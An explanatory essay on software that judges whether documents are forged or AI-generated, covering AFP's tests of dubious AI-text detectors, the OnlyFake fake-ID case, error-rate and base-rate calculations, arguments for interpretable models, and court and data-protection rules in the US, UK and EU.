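Some sellers of AI-text detectors profit from false accusations. In 2026, fact-checkers at the French news agency AFP tested JustDone, TextGuard and Refinely, three online tools that claim to estimate how much of a text is AI-generated. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, carried their findings. AFP submitted human-written samples in Dutch, Greek, Hungarian and English, and the tools gave all of them high AI scores, even passages from a Hungarian classic published in 1916. JustDone rated a human-written report on the war between the United States and Iran as 88% AI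 content, then offered to "humanise" the text for up to $9.99.

The tools also flagged nonsense, and a verdict that doesn't depend on the text is worthless. JustDone and Refinely seemed to work without an internet connection, which AFP took as a sign that their results might be scripted. This isn't conclusive, because a small detector can run on the user's own computer. JustDone told AFP that its free version used a lighter model and might be less precise. That would explain some mistakes, but it doesn't explain well why every human-written sample scored high. TextGuard replied that its results were "considered accurate within our technology", which gives customers no way to check them.

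The remedy, "humanising" software, can harm an honest buyer. Debora Weber-Wulff, an academic in Germany who has studied detection tools, told AFP that such software often produces "tortured phrases", jargon or nonsense in place of the normal words. A student who wrote her own essay and then paid to have it humanised would submit text that a machine had altered. The tools were marketed to students and academics, and two were advertised as having users at institutions such as Cornell University. Cornell said it had no established relations with any company that sells AI detectors.

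Such a score can also be used to attack political opponents. Earlier in 2026, influencers who supported Hungary's government claimed that a document setting out the opposition's election campaign was entirely AI-generated, and circulated screenshots of results from JustDone as evidence. A screenshot shows a percentage, but it doesn't establish what text somebody pasted in or whether the tool would have given the same percentage to a page of Hungarian literature. AFP later ran tests that partly addressed these gaps.

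AFP calls the influencers' claim unfounded. Its tests discredit the screenshots but don't establish who wrote the document, which would require drafts or accounts from people who took part in the writing. The plan could still have been the opposition's even if a chatbot had drafted every page. Researchers use the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage people gain by dismissing authentic material as an AI fabrication, and a bogus detector helps them by making the dismissal look like the result of a measurement.

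### Forgeries that passed

Unlike a wrongly accused person, a forger whose document passes has no reason to complain. OnlyFake sold fake identity documents from about 2021 to 2024. *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, reports that its operator, Yurii Nazarenko, pleaded guilty in February 2026 to conspiracy to commit identity-document fraud. Customers had used his website to generate at least 10,000 images, and he agreed to forfeit $1.2 million.

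The site sold pictures of documents that had never physically existed. A customer could choose a driving licence from any US state or a passport from one of about 56 other countries, and have it look like either a scan or a photograph of the document lying on a table. Many banks and cryptocurrency exchanges accept such pictures when someone opens an account, so a forger applying to one of them doesn't need special paper or a chip with a valid government signature.

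Frank on Fraud's *OnlyFake Boss Arrested For Creating 10,000 Fake Digital IDs* describes the best-documented case of a fake document passing a check. Joseph Cox, a journalist at 404 Media, bought a fake British passport from OnlyFake in February 2024 and used it to pass the identity checks of OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange, on his first attempt. Undercover FBI agents bought five documents from OnlyFake that May and June.

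Cox's test proves that one picture got through one company's checks. The prosecutors say that OnlyFake's products let customers get round identity checks and launder money, but they don't say how many of the 10,000 pictures banks accepted. Some customers may have failed repeatedly, and others may have bought several pictures for each account they opened. OKX could have caught the fake by asking to read the chip in the physical passport, which Cox could not have produced.

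### How errors come to light

In the bank cases, people corrected the errors by checking with the documents' sources. An ombudsman obtained the original statements, and an investigator asked the DVLA. Nobody cleared a document by studying the software's output more closely. The cases are therefore good evidence that such errors happen and that going back to the source can correct them.

These cases don't show how often the errors happen. Full Fact says it didn't try to establish how common false positives are, and AFP was investigating tools it suspected were fraudulent. The Financial Ombudsman Service sees only customers who discover what a lender has recorded about them and pursue a complaint. Newby's family could afford a lawsuit, but most students can't, and if a student agrees to attend a workshop over an essay she wrote herself, the university's files will record her case as a correct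 detection. Estimating a rate requires documents of known origin, as in the laboratory tests, or a random sample of past decisions rechecked with the issuers. The sample would also have to include documents that passed, since no one has complained about those.

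## How much weight a verdict without reasons deserves

A lender who knows the system's two error rates and the base rate can calculate how far a bare verdict should change his mind, even if he doesn't know how the software works. The calculation is easy, but finding error rates that apply to the document in front of him is much harder, and most of the disagreement about unexplained verdicts comes from that difficulty.

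### From error rates to a probability

In the Remote Identity Validation Rally, Incode's system rejected 0.6% of genuine cards and passed 13.79% of forged ones, which gives a "forged" verdict a likelihood ratio of about 144. Suppose a bank runs 100,000 cards through a system with these error rates, and one card in 100 is forged. The system flags 862 of the 1,000 forgeries and 594 of the 99,000 genuine cards, so a flagged card has a 59% chance of being forged. If only one card in 1,000 is forged, the system flags 86 forgeries and 599 genuine cards, and the chance falls to 13%.

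There is a shortcut. Write the base rate as odds, such as 1 to 99, and multiply by the likelihood ratio. The result, 144 to 99, is the same 59%. The table applies this to the Rally's two named vendors, to its system 4, and to the lender's software from the first section, which is wrong 10% of the time in each direction:

| System | Flagged document is forged, if 1 in 100 are | Flagged document is forged, if 1 in 1,000 are | Passed document is forged, if 1 in 100 are | Passed document is forged, if 1 in 1,000 are |
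|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incode | 59% | 13% | 0.14% | 0.014% |
| Microblink | 24% | 3% | 0.009% | 0.0009% |
| Lender's software | 8% | 0.9% | 0.11% | 0.011% |
| System 4 | 0.93% | 0.093% | 3.3% | 0.33% |

The row for system 4 assumes that it rejected exactly 97% of genuine cards and passed exactly 10% of forged ones, but its real error rates were higher. Even on these figures, its "forged" verdict has a likelihood ratio of about 0.93, so a flag makes forgery slightly less likely, while a pass more than triples the odds of forgery.

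The figures for passed documents are low largely because of the base rate. A card that Incode's system passes has a 99.86% chance of being genuine, but that chance was already 99% before the check. The pass removed about six-sevenths of the 1% risk that the card was fake. A confidence figure printed beside a verdict does not replace this calculation. *Integrating AI Systems in Criminal Justice* (2025) warns that a probability reported by a model is no substitute for measured error rates.

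A likelihood ratio of 144 is also fragile because its denominator is very small. If the system rejected 3% of genuine cards instead of 0.6%, the ratio would drop to 29, and a flagged card would have a 22% chance of being forged instead of 59%. Thompson (2023), in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, shows how easily a change in threshold can cause such a drop. He fitted a statistical model to data from a large study of fingerprint examiners. The model represents perceived similarity as two overlapping bell curves, one for prints from the same finger and one for prints from different fingers. At the examiners' actual threshold, an identification had a likelihood ratio of about 500. Lowering the threshold by about a quarter of a standard deviation halved the ratio, and lowering it by about one standard deviation reduced the ratio to 39. A lower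 threshold adds few correct identifications, because the examiners were already making most of them, but it multiplies the false ones. Customers who see only verdicts won't know if a vendor has weakened every flag in the same way by lowering a detector's threshold to catch more forgeries.

Thompson also warns against counting evidence twice. If an examiner hears that the suspect has confessed and becomes more willing to declare a match, a jury that adds the match to the confession counts the confession twice. Software can cause the same mistake. If its verdict on a document takes account of an earlier fraud marker against the applicant, a lender who weighs the marker alongside the verdict counts the marker twice. Without reasons, the lender can't tell whether the verdict already includes the marker.

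### Whether a good track record is enough

Medicine provides the best-known argument for relying on results that nobody can explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Surgeons had a plausible theory for removing as much tissue as possible from patients with breast cancer, but clinical trials eventually showed it was false. If careful testing is often more trustworthy than the available explanations, a hospital that rejects an opaque diagnostic system for a less accurate one it can explain will leave some patients undiagnosed. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* reports that critics call the preference for explainable systems a "lethal prejudice".

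Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, develop a general theory along these lines. They wrote about computer simulations, which perform more steps than any person could check. In their view, a researcher is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it tends to produce true beliefs. They borrow an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. If a reliable machine made today's good espresso, tomorrow's is more likely to be good than if an unreliable machine had made today's by luck.

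Durán and Formanek require grounds for believing that a process is reliable, and they discuss four kinds. The first is verification and validation. For a document checker, verification would establish that the program does what its designers intended, such as applying the weights for a check digit in the right order, and validation would test its verdicts on documents of known origin. The second is robustness, or agreement between models that differ enough for their agreement to count as evidence. The others are a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge, which they consider rather weak by itself. A lender's own history is a poor guide because lenders seldom learn about the forgeries they accepted, so validation is the evidence most worth asking for.

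Durán, van der Vloed and colleagues (2024), in *From understanding to justifying*, apply the theory to software that compares faces and voices for criminal courts. They argue that a court can rely on a tested system without following its calculations, just as people can rely on a weather forecast without understanding meteorology. But they don't think accuracy is enough, and give as a counterexample a 2016 study that claimed to distinguish criminals from other people by their faces with about 90% accuracy. The pictures of criminals came from the police and the others from the web, so the network may have learned to tell the two sources apart. There was also no good reason to think that a face reveals criminality.

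That second objection is a useful test for document software. An altered balance can leave traces in a PDF for a detector to find, but no trace in a real payslip would show that the employer had inflated the salary. A vendor who claims to detect false income from the payslip alone needs to explain where that information comes from, even if the advertised accuracy is high.

Reliability theories also have a philosophical weakness. *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* defends such a theory but acknowledges that it shares the limitations of other "externalist" accounts, in which a belief can be justified by facts the believer doesn't know. This may be acceptable for a private belief, but a loan officer has to be able to defend a refusal. If the software is reliable but nobody has evidence of it, the applicant has been given no reason to accept the outcome.

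### The case for interpretable systems

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people shouldn't have to choose between an opaque system and a less accurate one. She wants developers to build models whose workings people can follow. She opposes the common practice of adding a second model to explain an opaque one, because the explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it matched the original model in every case, nobody would need the original. Babic and Cohen (2023) call such after-the-fact explanations "insincere-by-design".

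Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, but on data from one Florida county, a model with three short rules about age, sex and previous offences had similar error rates. Rudin says that when data consist of meaningful features like these, complex models often have no significant advantage.

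Garrett and Rudin (2024), in *The Right to a Glass Box*, extend the argument to criminal evidence, where they would make the government justify any system that people can't fully understand. In one case they describe, a federal judge ordered New York City's medical examiner to disclose the code of its software for analysing mixed DNA samples. Concerns about the software's accuracy came to light, and it later went out of use. Other courts have accepted similar programs partly because of studies by the companies that sell them.

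Rudin's argument works well for PDF files, which contain the kind of features she has in mind. Suppose a scoring system gives a bank statement four points if an earlier version in the file shows a different balance, two if the transactions don't add up, and one if an image editor saved it, and flags any statement with at least three points. An applicant's statement gets three because of its arithmetic and the editor. The applicant shows that she used the editor only to black out her account number, so the officer removes that point and asks her bank about the arithmetic. If he had only an opaque score of 0.83, he wouldn't know how much her explanation should lower it. Rudin makes the same point about judges, who have to combine the COMPAS score with facts it leaves out.

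The argument is weaker for photographs and scans. Rudin accepts that deep networks brought major gains in computer vision, although she thinks developers can make even these systems partly interpretable without losing accuracy. Babic and Cohen believe that interpretable models involve a real loss of performance. Some evidence from signatures is encouraging, because physically meaningful measurements did about as well as general-purpose networks. But much of the evidence in a photographed statement consists of faint compression patterns, which a loan officer couldn't judge even if the software described them perfectly.

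Rudin suggests two possible rules. One would ban an opaque model from certain high-stakes uses if an interpretable one performs equally well. The other would only require the seller to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A buyer can ask for that comparison without waiting for a law. If simple checks on fonts, dates and sums catch nearly as many forged PDFs as the vendor's network, the buyer gives up little by choosing them.

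Researchers disagree about how well people understand opaque systems. In *The opacity myth*, Morrison, Basu and colleagues (2022) reject the premise that developers of forensic machine-learning methods can't understand their own methods. Durán and colleagues say that nobody can state what the individual settings of a deep network represent. Both could be right. An engineer may understand how a network was built, trained and tested without being able to say why it flagged a particular balance, which is what the applicant needs to know.

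### Whether the track record covers this document

The best objection to relying on a track record alone is that it gives the average accuracy across many documents, not the accuracy for a particular one. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Barnett and colleagues give the example of a doctor who asks whether the model will be accurate for "my current patient". A loan officer likewise needs to know whether the verdict is right for the scanned statement being checked.

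Suppose a system has the same error rates on bank statements as Incode's had on identity cards. Suppose also that customers have printed and rescanned 2% of the genuine statements and 2% of the forged ones, and that the rest are direct downloads. Scanning makes false rejections more common, so the software rejects 20% of genuine scans but only 0.2% of genuine direct downloads, which still gives an overall rate of 0.6%. If one statement in 100 is forged, a flagged direct download has an 81% chance of being forged, while a flagged scan has a 4% chance. The published error rate and the 59% calculated from it are correct for all statements taken together, but 59% is far too low for direct downloads and far too high for scans.

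The 4% figure holds only if forgers scan their statements no more often than honest customers. If they scan ten times as often, perhaps to hide their edits, the chance rises to 30%. So the officer needs to know both how scanning affects the software and who tends to send scans.

A reason could help him decide how seriously to take the flag, because a bare verdict is the same whatever the software reacted to. If the software reported resampling across the whole page, he would recognise the effect of a scanner, but he would take the flag more seriously if it reported that one digit differed from its neighbours.

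A defender of track records has a good reply, which is that the vendor should measure error rates separately for each type and condition of document. Durán and colleagues describe how forensic voice experts already work this way, collecting recordings that resemble those in the case and using them to calibrate and test the system. According to Garrett and Rudin, a judge noted in 2019 that estimates of the New York DNA software's chance of a wrong conclusion ran to over 50% for samples from four or more people. A laboratory that knew this could have stopped using the software on such samples without understanding its code.

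However, testing every combination requires many genuine documents. To be 95% confident that a system rejects fewer than 1% of genuine documents of one kind, a tester needs to run about 300 of them with no rejections. With 50 banks, three statement designs each and four ways of sending the file, there are 600 combinations, so the tester would need 180,000 genuine statements. Vendors can combine similar groups, but then they are relying on a judgement about which differences matter.

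The tester also has to think of the relevant condition before testing for it. Rudin cites a medical network that had learned to use the word "portable" on X-ray images, which indicated the type of machine and not the patient's health. Nobody would have sorted the test images by that word without already suspecting the problem. Durán and colleagues acknowledge that if an expert overlooks a relevant condition, the likelihood ratio is no longer relevant to the question in the case and may be too high or too low. In interviews reported in *Probabilistic reporting and algorithms in forensic science*, three US defence lawyers worried that commercial secrecy hides a tool's limitations and so leads examiners to use it in conditions where they shouldn't.

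Testing by type therefore answers the objection only for conditions someone has thought of. Reasons can help with conditions nobody anticipated, but only if they reflect how the machine reached its verdict or the officer can check them against the document.

### Secrecy and what to disclose

Vendors and banks sometimes withhold reasons so that forgers can't learn what to fix. Rudin is sceptical of this argument. She thinks a system that people can game was probably badly designed, and that disclosure could encourage real improvement. If a credit score measures creditworthiness properly, someone who raises his score has become a better borrower.

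Revealing most signs of forgery helps forgers avoid detection. A forger who learns that the font gave away his fake bank statement can correct the font, and the statement will still be false. Digital signatures are an exception, because knowing that a bank signs its statements doesn't help anyone without the bank's private key. Publishing a detection method is therefore safe when defeating it requires something only the issuer has, rather than just more care.

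Forgers who can try repeatedly also learn from bare verdicts. Suppose a fake has one flaw, and the forger suspects 20 features. By correcting half of the features he still suspects each time, he could find the flaw in about five attempts, whereas he would learn it from an explanation after one. Withholding reasons therefore delays him by a few attempts, which helps if the bank notices and blocks repeated applications, but helps little if anyone can submit files without limit.

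Vendors can disclose more without publishing their method, and test results are the easiest place to start. A false rejection rate for scanned statements would help an honest applicant challenge a verdict but give a forger almost no help in avoiding detection. A table of false acceptance rates by issuing bank is more sensitive, because a forger could use it to choose which bank's statements to imitate. Vendors could publish the false rejection rate and give customers the table in confidence.

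An independent expert can also examine the system under a duty of secrecy. This would suit cases where the vendor can explain the verdict but wants to keep the explanation private. It is less useful for a network whose verdict has no explanation in words, although the expert could still run modified copies of the document to see what changes the result.

Companies also invoke trade secrecy, a reason unrelated to forgers. Garrett and Rudin describe a Pennsylvania court that refused independent scientists access to DNA software because the company couldn't have sold it if it were available for free. But giving one expert confidential access is very different from giving the software away. Ram, in *Innovating Criminal Justice*, argues that trade secrecy isn't needed to produce well-designed tools.

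The person affected can often receive a useful reason that reveals little about the technique. A lender could write, "We could not confirm the closing balance for March. Please ask your bank to confirm it." An honest applicant then knows what to do. A forger learns that the lender doubts a figure he knew was false, and that his other changes may have escaped notice. This may help him, but it usually does less harm than leaving honest people unable to respond.

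Delay can seriously harm the accused. Duke Law's *How to Protect Due Process Rights in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the case of Francisco Arteaga, whom police arrested for robbery after a face-recognition system matched his picture to surveillance footage. A court ordered prosecutors to give him details of the system, and he won his appeal, but he spent nearly four years in pretrial detention while he fought for the information.

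### What each mistake costs

Deciding how to act on a probability of forgery also requires weighing the two kinds of mistake, because one can be much worse than the other. Thompson gives a correct verdict in a criminal trial a value of +1, a false acquittal −1 and a false conviction −10. With those values, convicting is better only when the probability of guilt exceeds 11/13, or about 85%. A flagged card with a 59% chance of being forged would fall well short of that threshold.

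A lender can also check with the bank. Suppose that accepting a forged statement costs £2,000 on average, refusing an honest applicant costs £500 including the harm to her, and a call that settles the matter costs £10. Accepting without a call is best only if the chance of forgery is below 0.5%, and refusing without one is best only if it is above 98%. Between those figures he should call. Because the check is so cheap and decisive, the software's verdict should mainly determine whom to check.

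The result depends on whose losses the lender counts. If he counts only the £50 of business he loses by refusing an honest applicant, refusing without a call becomes his best option once the chance of forgery reaches 80%. Suppose one statement in 20 is forged and his system performs like Incode's, so a flagged statement has an 88% chance of being forged. He would save money by refusing everyone it flagged, and the honest applicants among them would bear nearly all the loss.

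Costs should also determine the threshold. Take the imaginary detector from the section on laboratory tests, which at a threshold of 0.50 passes 45% of forgeries and rejects 4% of genuine documents. At 0.20 those rates are 12% and 30%, and at 0.05 they are 1% and 75%. For 1,000 statements, ten of them forged, the costs using the £500 figure would be:

| Threshold | Staff call about every flag | System refuses every flag |
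|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | £9,500 | £28,800 |
| 0.20 | £5,500 | £150,900 |
| 0.05 | £7,700 | £371,500 |

If staff call about every flag, the middle threshold is best, even though it flags nearly a third of honest applicants. If the system refuses people automatically, all three thresholds are worse than having no detector, because accepting every statement would cost only £20,000. The same software can therefore be useful for choosing whom to check but harmful when it makes the final decision. Similarly, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* finds a compelling case against opaque medical systems that act autonomously, but not against every medical tool that lacks an explanation.

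### One flagged bank statement

In the earlier example, the lender's software marked an applicant's bank statement "suspicious", and the officer has only that verdict. The applicant had printed and scanned the statement because the lender's website rejected the bank's original file.

The officer first asks the vendor for test results on scanned bank statements, from the same software version and threshold. Suppose the software flagged 40 of 400 genuine scans and 70 of 100 forged ones. The likelihood ratio is 70% divided by 10%, or 7. With so few documents, the true figure could plausibly be from about 5 to 10. If the vendor has tested only direct downloads, the officer has no reliable figure for this bank statement and should treat the flag only as a reason to make further checks. He also asks whether the score uses anything besides the document, such as the applicant's address, so that he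 doesn't count that evidence twice.

He then needs a base rate, which can't be the share of statements that the software flags, because that includes false alarms. Suppose the lender recently checked a random sample of 500 statements with the issuing banks and found ten forgeries. That is 2%, or odds of 1 to 49. Multiplying by 7 gives odds of 1 to 7, so the chance that the applicant's statement is forged is one in eight, or 12.5%. "Suspicious" is a fair description because the risk has risen from 2%, but the statement is still probably genuine.

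The officer can now learn far more by checking the statement's provenance than by studying the scan further. He asks the applicant for the bank's original file and verifies its digital signature, if it has one. Otherwise he gets her permission to contact the bank, using a number from the bank's website, not the statement. He asks the bank to confirm particular dates, payees and balances, because a general answer such as "the information doesn't match" could have an innocent cause. If something differs, he shows it to her and asks about it before drawing a conclusion.

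While he waits, he might run the scan through a second detector. Suppose it also has a likelihood ratio of 7 on scanned statements and also flags this one. If the two detectors made mistakes independently, the chance of forgery would rise from 12.5% to 50%. But similar detectors tend to fail on the same documents, as the multimodal models did on receipts and other pictures. If the second detector flags 90% of the forged scans that the first flagged, and also 80% of the genuine ones, its agreement multiplies the odds of forgery by only 1.125, which raises the chance to about 14%. Unless someone has measured how often the two systems make the same mistakes, he should treat the second flag as weak support. Adding up the transactions himself would give him a different kind of evidence.

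If the bank doesn't answer, he has to decide with a one-in-eight chance that the statement is forged. On the costs above, accepting it would lose £250 on average and refusing it about £440. Spending a little more on other evidence, such as confirmation of her salary from her employer, would be better than either. He would need a much higher probability of forgery to report her to a fraud database than to refuse the loan, because other lenders would act on the report for years.

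Finally, he records the verdict, the score if the vendor will supply it, the software version and threshold, the test results he used, his estimate of the base rate, and what the bank and the applicant told him. He also records which of these decided the matter. The law may require more. If the vendor later discovers that the software mishandles scans from a certain model of printer, the lender can find the affected applicants and work out which decisions would have been different.

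## What courts, regulators and professional standards require

A lender who relies on his software's verdict in court mainly has to show that the method is reliable. If he uses the verdict to refuse a loan, data protection or credit law may entitle the applicant to reasons or to a human review. Technical standards set test limits for software but usually give the applicant no rights.

### Experts in court

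Courts distrusted unexplained conclusions long before software checked documents. In *Davie v Edinburgh Magistrates* (1953), a property owner blamed the city's blasting for damaging his building. The city argued that the Scottish court had to accept its expert's opinion because no other expert had contradicted it. The court disagreed, and Lord Cooper held that an expert must give the judge or jury the scientific criteria for testing a conclusion. A bare assertion normally carries little weight, however eminent the expert, because nobody can test it in cross-examination.

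The US Supreme Court took a similar view in *General Electric v Joiner* (1997), where an electrician's experts attributed his lung cancer partly to chemicals called PCBs. They relied in part on studies of infant mice given massive doses. The Court held that a judge may exclude an opinion if only the expert's say-so connects it to the data.

In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires a party calling an expert to show that the testimony will probably help the court, rests on sufficient facts and applies reliable methods reliably to the case. If a document examiner testified that a bank statement was forged because her software flagged it, she would need evidence that the software works on statements of that kind, and the other side could question her about it. But Rule 702 doesn't expressly require her to know why the software flagged that statement.

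Measured error rates only partly meet Lord Cooper's demand, because a judge can examine how testers obtained them but can't test the finding about the particular page.

### Machine output without an expert

A party can try to avoid these conditions by leaving out the expert. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply when the witness merely "pressed the button" on a face-recognition system. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin, in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), writes that no US evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator. Presumably, a loan officer could likewise testify that his software returned "forged" for a document.

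The committee that Furman chairs drafted Rule 707 to close this gap. Machine output that would count as expert opinion if it came from a person would have to meet the conditions of Rule 702. The committee published the first draft for comment in August 2025. According to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the American Association for Justice objected that the draft could also cover location data and surveillance footage that courts routinely admit. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that the US Department of Justice thought the rule "would serve little purpose" because existing rules already cover the evidence that matters.

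In May 2026 the committee revised the draft but decided not to advance it. The new version would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output. Other proof would be enough only in exceptional circumstances.

The revised draft also has an explanatory note on systems nobody can explain. Under it, the judge should in most cases find that the party has not shown the method to be reliable. The party could overcome this by having an expert describe how developers trained the system and by producing, for example, validation studies that show a low error rate.

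The note gives judges several things to consider:

- whether the training data represent the population in the case
- whether anyone has validated the system in sufficiently similar circumstances
- whether independent evaluators have tested it, and whether they and the other side can get access to it
- whether the other side has learned enough about how and why it works

A vendor's claim of "99.8% accuracy" would not answer any of these questions. The 500 scanned statements in the earlier example would help with validation, but the draft gives no figure for a "low" error rate. A judge could reasonably find a 10% false rejection rate too high even if the tests that measured it were excellent.

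The rule may never take effect. Speakers at expert panels in Boston on 15 October 2026 struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from "ordinary uses of software", according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). Overley (2026), in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, reported on 3 November that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. In the meantime, a party in a civil case who offers AI output usually has to show only that it is relevant and authentic, according to National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026).

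"Authentic" here means that the output is what the party claims it is. Under Rule 902(13), a written certificate can establish that a printout came from a certain system. The certificate doesn't establish that the system was right, so an authentic printout can still contain a mistaken verdict.

Bellin proposes instead using the rule against hearsay, which generally keeps out statements made outside court when a party offers them as true. The committee thinks that rule probably doesn't apply, because the remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine whoever made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine a program.

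### Challenging a document as a deepfake

Furman's committee has also drafted a Rule 901(c) for evidence that the other side calls an AI fabrication. The challenger would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that the item was fabricated with generative AI. The party offering the item would then have to show that the item is more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than courts normally apply to authentication.

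The draft doesn't make clear whether a detector's verdict could satisfy the first step. The flag on the scanned bank statement in the last section raised the chance of forgery to only 12.5%, so it shouldn't be enough by itself. A flag from a more accurate system, or one supported by other evidence, might be. The draft also covers only generative AI, so it wouldn't apply to someone who changed a salary with an ordinary image editor. The committee is considering whether to broaden the wording.

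The committee is keeping this draft in reserve because courts have seen few such disputes. According to Baker Botts, 15 of 931 judges surveyed had seen one. That count can't include fakes that nobody challenged.

Ontario may act sooner. Its Civil Rules Committee has sent a proposal to the attorney general, though the final text was still to come in November 2026. In Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026), a member of the subcommittee that worked on the proposal describes a duty to disclose the AI system, its training methods and the prompts. Disclosing the prompt is useful if somebody asked a chatbot whether a receipt was real, because a leading question could have influenced the answer. But most tampering detectors have no prompt, and a description of a detector's training doesn't explain why it flagged a particular balance.

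### The English presumption about computers

In criminal cases in England and Wales, courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sets out the history. From 1984, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act required proof that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault hadn't affected the document. Parliament followed the Law Commission's recommendation to repeal the section, and the presumption replaced it in 2000. If the defendant shows that the software may have malfunctioned, the prosecution must prove that it worked.

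Evidence of a fault is hard to find when someone else owns the system. Hundreds of sub-postmasters, who ran local post offices, were wrongly convicted based on figures from Horizon, the Post Office's faulty accounting software. After that scandal, the ministry asked for views on the presumption between January and April 2025. It proposed that any reform should cover "automated fraud or plagiarism detection software" but exclude breathalyser readouts and material that a device only records, such as photographs and text messages. The reform would therefore cover a forgery verdict but not the scan it was based on.

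The review has not yet led to a settled replacement. In Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), Baroness Chakrabarti presents an amendment on the subject, supported by two peers who had fought for the sub-postmasters. GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* reports that a minister, Lord Stockwood, said work was under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion". Lawal, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence*, regard both the old test in section 69 and the presumption as outdated.

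Neither rule suits a detector very well, because both are about whether a computer malfunctioned. A detector can run as its developers intended and still reject one genuine statement in ten, so proving that it was "operating properly" wouldn't strengthen its verdict. The defendant needs the detector's error rates on similar documents, but the presumption doesn't require the prosecution to produce them.

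### Automated decisions under data protection law

Most people who receive a bad verdict on a document never appear in a criminal court. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people from decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. A company may still make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

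In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the EU Court of Justice partly closed a loophole that the word "solely" seems to leave. The software's vendor could claim only to supply information, and the lender could claim that an employee decides. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied a score to a lender who refused someone a loan. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had no way to get an explanation, since the lender couldn't explain the score and the agency wouldn't have had to.

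The loan applicant with the "suspicious" bank statement was in much the same position. *SCHUFA* was about a person's ability to pay, however, and the court didn't decide whether the judgment also covers verdicts on a document's authenticity. Extending it to them seems reasonable, since the software processes the applicant's personal data and a flag can lead the lender to refuse her the loan. A lender would have a good argument that he doesn't draw strongly on the software if he calls the bank about every flag and follows the bank's answer, but not if his system automatically refuses everyone it flags.

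An employee who reviews each verdict and nearly always agrees falls between these two cases. EU data protection authorities don't accept token human involvement, so the employee must have the authority and the ability to change the result. In the experiments with faces and videos, people moved towards the machine's answer even when it was wrong, which suggests why formal authority isn't enough.

Article 15 of the GDPR gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment found her credit inadequate. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving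 her a complicated formula would not meet this requirement, but it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

That last suggestion is important for neural networks, because a vendor can find out what would have changed a verdict without understanding the network's calculations. The corrected copy of the payslip in the section on explanations was a test of this kind. The answer helps the applicant if the software would have passed the bank's original PDF, because she can send it. But she can do almost nothing with the information that it would have passed a page with more even compression.

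The Court also held that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the secret against the person's right to know. National law can't make refusing access to trade secrets the general rule. This fits the proposal in the last section to let an independent reviewer see a confidential reason. However, Article 23 of the GDPR lets countries restrict these rights by law where necessary and proportionate to prevent crime, which may give lenders another ground for keeping signs of forgery secret.

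The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the country's version of these rules to allow solely automated decisions more freely when they don't involve sensitive data, such as health records. The person affected can still ask for information, give their side, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. British courts may consider *SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* but don't have to follow them.

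Neither version of the GDPR sets a maximum false rejection rate. An applicant might therefore receive a clear explanation of a poor detector's verdict and a review by someone who doesn't know how often the detector is wrong.

### What the EU AI Act covers

For uses of AI that the EU's AI Act classifies as high-risk, Article 86 lets a person affected by a decision ask whoever used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

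Whether a document checker counts as high-risk depends on who uses it and for what. Annex III of the Act lists the relevant uses:

| Use of the software | Position under Annex III |
|---|---|
| Police assess the reliability of evidence in a criminal investigation | Listed |
| Officials assess the reliability of evidence in an asylum, visa or residence application | Listed |
| Border officers verify a passport | Excluded from the entry on identifying people |
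| A bank checks statements for fraud | Excluded from the entry on creditworthiness |
| A university checks an essay for AI-generated text | Unclear, since the entry on prohibited behaviour covers conduct "during tests" |

The exception for travel documents applies only to the entry on detecting, recognising or identifying people in migration, asylum and border control. The separate entry on examining applications has no such exception. On that wording, software that checks a passport at an airport gate would normally not be high-risk, but the same software could be if officials used it to assess the passport as evidence in an asylum claim.

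The EU AI Act's exclusion for fraud detection matters most for the lender. The Act classes a model that scores an applicant's ability to repay as high-risk, but that entry excludes systems that detect financial fraud. The applicant may therefore have a right under Article 86 to an explanation of a low credit score but not of the flag on her bank statement, even if the flag is why the lender refused the loan. To get an explanation of the flag, she would have to rely on the GDPR.

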